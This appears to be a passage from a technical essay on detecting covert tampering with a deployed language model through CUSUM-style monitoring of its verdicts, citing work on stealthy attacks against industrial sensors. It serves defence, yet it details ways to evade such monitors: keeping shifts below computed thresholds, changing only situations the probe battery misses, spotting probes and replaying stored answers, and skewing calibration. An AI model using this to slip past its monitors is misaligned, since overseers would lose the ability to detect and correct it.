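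The most important difference from drug and vaccine surveillance is that someone who tampers with a model can adapt to the monitor. The rate of Guillain–Barré syndrome in the Datalink's hospitals does not change when the CDC publishes its alarm limit, but a tamperer who learned the limit could keep the shift below it, or leave the monitored topics alone. If the monitor uses MaxSPRT, they could wait until the surveillance period ends. They could also disturb the answers to the control questions, so that empirical calibration raises the limit for the moral ones. Kulldorff and Silva calculate a 73% chance of detecting a doubled risk by assuming that the risk stays doubled regardless of the monitoring, and a tamperer has good reason to break that assumption.

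## What can a monitor guarantee against someone who keeps the shift small?

A tamperer who knows how often a monitor raises false alarms can choose a shift so small that the monitor would take almost as long to detect it as to raise a false alarm. The operator cannot rule this out, but can calculate how large such a shift could be and how many answers it could change before the alarm.

### How long a small shift can stay hidden

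Under Lorden's law, the best achievable delay grows only with ln γ if the size of the shift is fixed. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, instead studied an adversary who knows γ and makes the shift smaller as γ grows. They modelled the data as a continuous random path, for which the Brownian formulas are exact. In 2026, Ramtin and colleagues extended the results to separate observations, which can include verdicts.

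The delay depends on γD, the average evidence that a changed model would give over one false-alarm interval.

| As γ grows, γD | Best achievable delay |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | about ln(γD) / D |
| approaches a positive number | a fixed fraction of γ |
| shrinks to zero | about γ |

Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary *covert* if the delay grows in proportion to γ, as it does in the last two rows. An alarm is then weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would trigger one after a similar time.

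These are the delays of a CUSUM whose scores match the actual shift. No other detector with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay on the same verdicts. The proofs assume that the shift stays the same size once it begins, so they don't cover a tamperer who keeps adjusting it.

### The largest hidden shift in a verdict

A convenient dividing line is D = 1/γ, where a changed model gives one unit of evidence per false-alarm interval. For a rate p that shifts by a small δ, setting D ≈ δ²/(2p(1 − p)) equal to 1/γ gives

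δ ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/γ).

With p = 0.8 and γ = 100,000, δ is √(0.32/100,000) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. The "wrong" rate would fall from 80% to 79.82%.

To find the delay, the operator first solves eʰ − h − 1 = γD = 1, which gives h ≈ 1.15. The average delay is then

(h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D ≈ 0.46γ,

or about 46,000 probes. At 200 probes a day, that is 232 days, compared with 500 days between false alarms. A chart tuned to a three-point fall would take about 64,000 probes. Within a year, that chart would have roughly a 68% chance of raising an alarm if the rate had fallen by 0.18 points, and a 52% chance if nothing had changed.

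In practice, larger shifts than this can stay hidden. The calculation assumes a perfectly known baseline, but measuring the baseline with a standard error of δ takes γ/2 calibration answers, or 50,000 here. It also assumes independent verdicts from a stable service, but Kaplan found differences between server instances of up to three points, more than 16 times δ.

Sending more probes lowers the cap slowly. If the operator sends 20,000 probes a day instead of 200 and still accepts one false alarm every 500 days, γ is 10 million and δ is 0.018 points. The hundredfold increase in probes cuts the hidden shift only tenfold. The baseline would need five million calibration answers to match.

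### How much harm comes before the alarm

Ramtin and colleagues measure *damage* as the average delay multiplied by a quantity that increases with the divergence between the two distributions. If that quantity is the square root of the divergence, damage is proportional to the size of the shift times the delay. For a model, this corresponds to the number of verdicts that differ from those the approved version would have given.

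Suppose users ask a model one million questions a day of the kind the battery represents. The figures in the table are for 200 probes a day, γ = 100,000 and a CUSUM tuned to each shift.

| Fall in the "wrong" rate from 80% | Average delay in days | Fewer "wrong" verdicts per day | Total before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8.5 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 point | 42 | 10,000 | 420,000 |
| 0.5 points | 96 | 5,000 | 480,000 |
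| 0.18 points | 232 | 1,800 | 420,000 |
| 0.1 points | 314 | 1,000 | 310,000 |

A larger shift changes more answers each day but triggers the alarm sooner. For a constant shift of any size, the average number of answers changed before the alarm is at most about 490,000. With a single chart tuned to a three-point fall, the maximum is about 780,000. Monitoring therefore limits the harm from a broad covert shift but can't rule it out. These figures are averages, and an unlucky operator could wait much longer for the alarm.

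In both papers, the maximum damage grows in proportion to √γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer at the same probe rate therefore roughly triples the maximum damage. If the operator instead accepts a false alarm every 50 days, the maximum falls from 490,000 to about 150,000, but there are ten times as many false alarms to investigate. Sending a hundred times as many probes would lower the maximum from 490,000 to about 49,000 without adding false alarms.

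The damage measure affects which shifts look worst. If damage is the number of changed answers, a slight leniency across a million conversations counts the same as a severe one in a few thousand. If harm grew with the square of the shift, damage would be proportional to D times the delay, a product of about ln(γD) when γD is large, so larger shifts would do more harm than hidden ones. An operator who mainly fears dramatic failures can worry less about a fall of 0.18 points than one who fears a gradual influence on public opinion.

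### What industrial control adds

Engineers who protect water works, chemical plants and power grids face a similar problem when an attacker falsifies sensor readings. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging a detector by the harm an attacker can still do without being detected. The paper plots this harm against the time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm at the same rate of false alarms.

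*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) used this kind of comparison for detectors with and without memory. A controller predicts each sensor reading, and the detector converts the prediction errors into a single distance, z. The memoryless detector, called chi-squared, raises an alarm when one value of z exceeds a threshold α. The detector with memory, CUSUM, accumulates z − b, for a constant b, instead of log-likelihood ratios.

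They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system, can rewrite every sensor reading and never triggers an alarm. In a stable plant, their bound on the lasting error is proportional to √α for the memoryless detector and √b for the CUSUM. The memoryless detector's bound is therefore √(α/b) times as large, which came to 1.28 times in a simulated chemical reactor with both detectors set to a 2% false alarm rate.

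The advantage of memory grows as false alarms become rarer. With two sensors and b close to its minimum of 2, the formula gives a factor of about 1.5 at a 10% false alarm rate and 2.1 at 1%. Reducing false alarms requires a higher α in the memoryless detector, but in the CUSUM it can be done by raising the limit and leaving b unchanged. The higher limit lets the attacker do more at the start, but that effect fades. If the plant is unstable without correction, the error can grow without bound under either detector.

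The comparison is similar for verdicts. A memoryless Shewhart chart of daily counts from 200 probes takes about 135 days to signal a one-point fall. At a million questions a day, about 1.35 million verdicts change before it signals, which is close to the chart's maximum for any constant shift. The maximum for a CUSUM tuned to three points was 780,000, so the Shewhart chart allows about 1.7 times as many changed verdicts, even though it raises false alarms slightly more often.

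*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also attributes missed gradual attacks to a lack of memory, and adds that adversaries can exploit fixed thresholds by changing the relationships between sensors rather than individual readings. A model changed in the same way would become stricter about one group of people and more lenient about another, while its average for the topic stayed the same. To detect this, a monitor has to use matched probes that differ only in whom they describe and chart the difference between the answers.

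A CUSUM can also miss patterns that another test would detect. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) added two tests to the detectors on a simulated ground vehicle. One checked whether prediction errors were symmetric around zero, and the other checked whether they rose and fell in a random order. They set every detector to a 5% false alarm rate and tried two kinds of manipulation. The CUSUM's alarm rate stayed at or below 5% for both. The symmetry test raised an alarm more than 99% of the time for one manipulation, and the order test 100% of the time for the other.

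That comparison favors the new tests, because this CUSUM added up the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction, which a CUSUM on verdicts does record. But the CUSUM in the comparison also caught a third manipulation that passed both new tests, so the detectors complemented one another. Bonczek and colleagues calculate that with both new tests in place and long observation windows, an attacker can hold the error at its limit only about 29% of the time.

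A monitor can also usefully test whether a model's verdicts are too regular. If 200 daily probes each have an 80% chance of "wrong", the daily count should have a standard deviation of about 5.7. A standard deviation half that size over two months would be very unlikely by chance. It could mean that something is returning stored replies to recognized probes, even if the average is exactly as expected.

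### A change outside the battery

These caps apply only to changes that affect the answers to the probes. If a change affects only situations that the battery does not sample, the distribution of recorded verdicts stays the same and D is zero. The chart will keep raising false alarms at its usual rate, and repeating the probes will not reveal the change.

This gap can allow more harm than a broad hidden shift. A model that reverses its judgment on 1% of a million daily questions could change up to 10,000 answers a day, and the monitor would raise an alarm only by chance. The broad fall of 0.18 points changes 1,800 answers a day and is detected after 232 days on average.

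The number of different situations in the battery matters more here than the number of times the monitor repeats each one. If a change affects a share f of situations and the operator draws k situations at random from real use, the chance that none of them is affected is (1 − f)ᵏ. For a change affecting 1% of situations, a battery of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it, and a battery of 300 has a 5% chance. For a change affecting 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 situations to bring that chance down to 5%.

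A monitor can detect a shift that affects only one dilemma if that dilemma has its own chart. When the rate at which the model answers "wrong" drops from 80% to 20%, each answer gives about 300 times as much evidence of a shift as it would if the rate dropped to 77%. But the same reversal would change the average across 300 dilemmas by only 0.2 percentage points.

Wider coverage takes many more model calls, mainly for calibration. At 500 answers each, 300 dilemmas take 150,000 calls before monitoring begins. The calculation also fails if the sample leaves out certain users, languages or products, or if the change depends on something that had never happened when the operator drew the sample. It cannot rule out a shift in a rare situation that someone has deliberately chosen.

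### Fresh probes and the difficulty of hiding them

If the operator draws new questions from real conversations every day, a narrow change becomes a small shift in the average. A reversal from 80% to 20% on 0.3% of questions lowers the overall rate by 0.18 percentage points, so the same cap applies to it as to a broad change. This takes roughly four times as many calls, because the operator must also send each new question to the stored copy of the approved model.

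Keeping the probes confidential is harder when the suspected tamperer can watch the traffic. Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, studied a defender who must probe a system without an adversary noticing. In their model, the defender can get evidence of a change only by probing, not by ordinary observation. The defender also knows the chance of a change at each step, so it could declare one without probing by waiting until a change has probably happened.

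To stay hidden, the defender has to probe less often as the permitted chance of a false alarm gets smaller. If L is the logarithm of one over that chance, the detection delay grows in proportion to L with or without hidden probes, and the probes shorten it only by an amount proportional to √L. Lo and Bloch found that the probes helped in numerical examples at moderate false-alarm levels, but the time saved becomes a smaller fraction of the delay as the permitted chance of a false alarm falls.

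This limit applies only if probes differ statistically from ordinary requests. If they don't, the adversary can't detect them, and the operator can send as many as the budget allows. Replayed user conversations are therefore better than rare but obvious test questions. Probes also have to resemble ordinary requests in their accounts, timing and volume as well as their wording. Lo and Bloch's model leaves out the evidence an operator could get by scoring ordinary conversations too.

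### Keeping the monitor's own state private

The CUSUM attack that Murguia and Ruths analysed requires the attacker to know the exact value of the running total when the attack begins. They call this an inherent advantage of CUSUM over memoryless detectors, because the total is never sent over the network and an outsider would need the complete history to reconstruct it. The operator of a model monitor should likewise hide the running totals from anyone who can edit the model. Publishing results after a delay would still let outsiders audit the record.

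A defender can also vary the alarm limit. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) let the defender draw the limit at random for each period. The attacker knows the possible limits and how likely each one is, but not which applies. The defender's loss is the burden of false alarms plus the damage from an undetected attack. The paper gives an exact condition for random switching to be the best strategy and a way to calculate the probability of using each limit.

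An operator could, for example, use γ = 20,000 in a randomly chosen tenth of the months and 180,000 in the rest, which would produce false alarms about as often as a constant 100,000. Changing a limit in software costs little, whereas Umsonst and colleagues note that reconfiguring large infrastructure can be expensive. The benefit for verdicts is uncertain because the attacker in their paper controls the detector's input exactly, but someone who shifts a model's probabilities does not control each verdict. A secret limit also adds no information to the verdicts, so it cannot make a shift of 0.18 points easy to detect.

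### Independent monitors and control over changes

Several organizations can monitor the same model with their own probes, judge models and staff. This makes it harder for one insider to alter both the model and the evidence, and each organization may cover situations that the others miss. If ten monitors each run 200 probes a day and pool the results, the largest shift that could stay hidden would fall from 0.18 points to about 0.06, with one false alarm between them every 500 days. If each monitor instead raises its own alarms at that rate, there will be a false alarm about every 50 days. Monitors that use the same judge model can all make the same mistake.

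The monitor also needs a frozen baseline. Ten successive falls of 0.18 percentage points add up to 1.8 points. A CUSUM that still used the original 80% as its baseline would usually detect this within about three weeks, but one with a rolling baseline could miss it because the baseline would move down after each fall. However, a frozen baseline causes more alarms from harmless server changes.

Restricting who can edit the weights and prompts is the main protection against changes the battery does not cover, because it does not depend on noticing their effects. A company can require a second person to approve every change, enforce this in the deployment software, and use attestation to confirm which version is running. Such a rule might have stopped the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt. A second approval would slow urgent repairs and would not help if the approvers collude or misjudge a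 change. The people who can edit the model should also be unable to change the monitor's baseline, limits, judge or stored replies.

The operator can limit how long an unauthorized edit lasts by reloading the approved weights and prompt from a protected copy every month, even without an alarm. At a million questions a day, a hidden fall of 0.18 points could change about 54,000 verdicts before the next reload, instead of an average of 420,000 before the alarm. The reload would also remove a narrow change that no probe had covered. It fails if the tamperer can repeat the edit or has altered the protected copy, so the operator has to check the copy's hash and find the cause of any unexplained difference.
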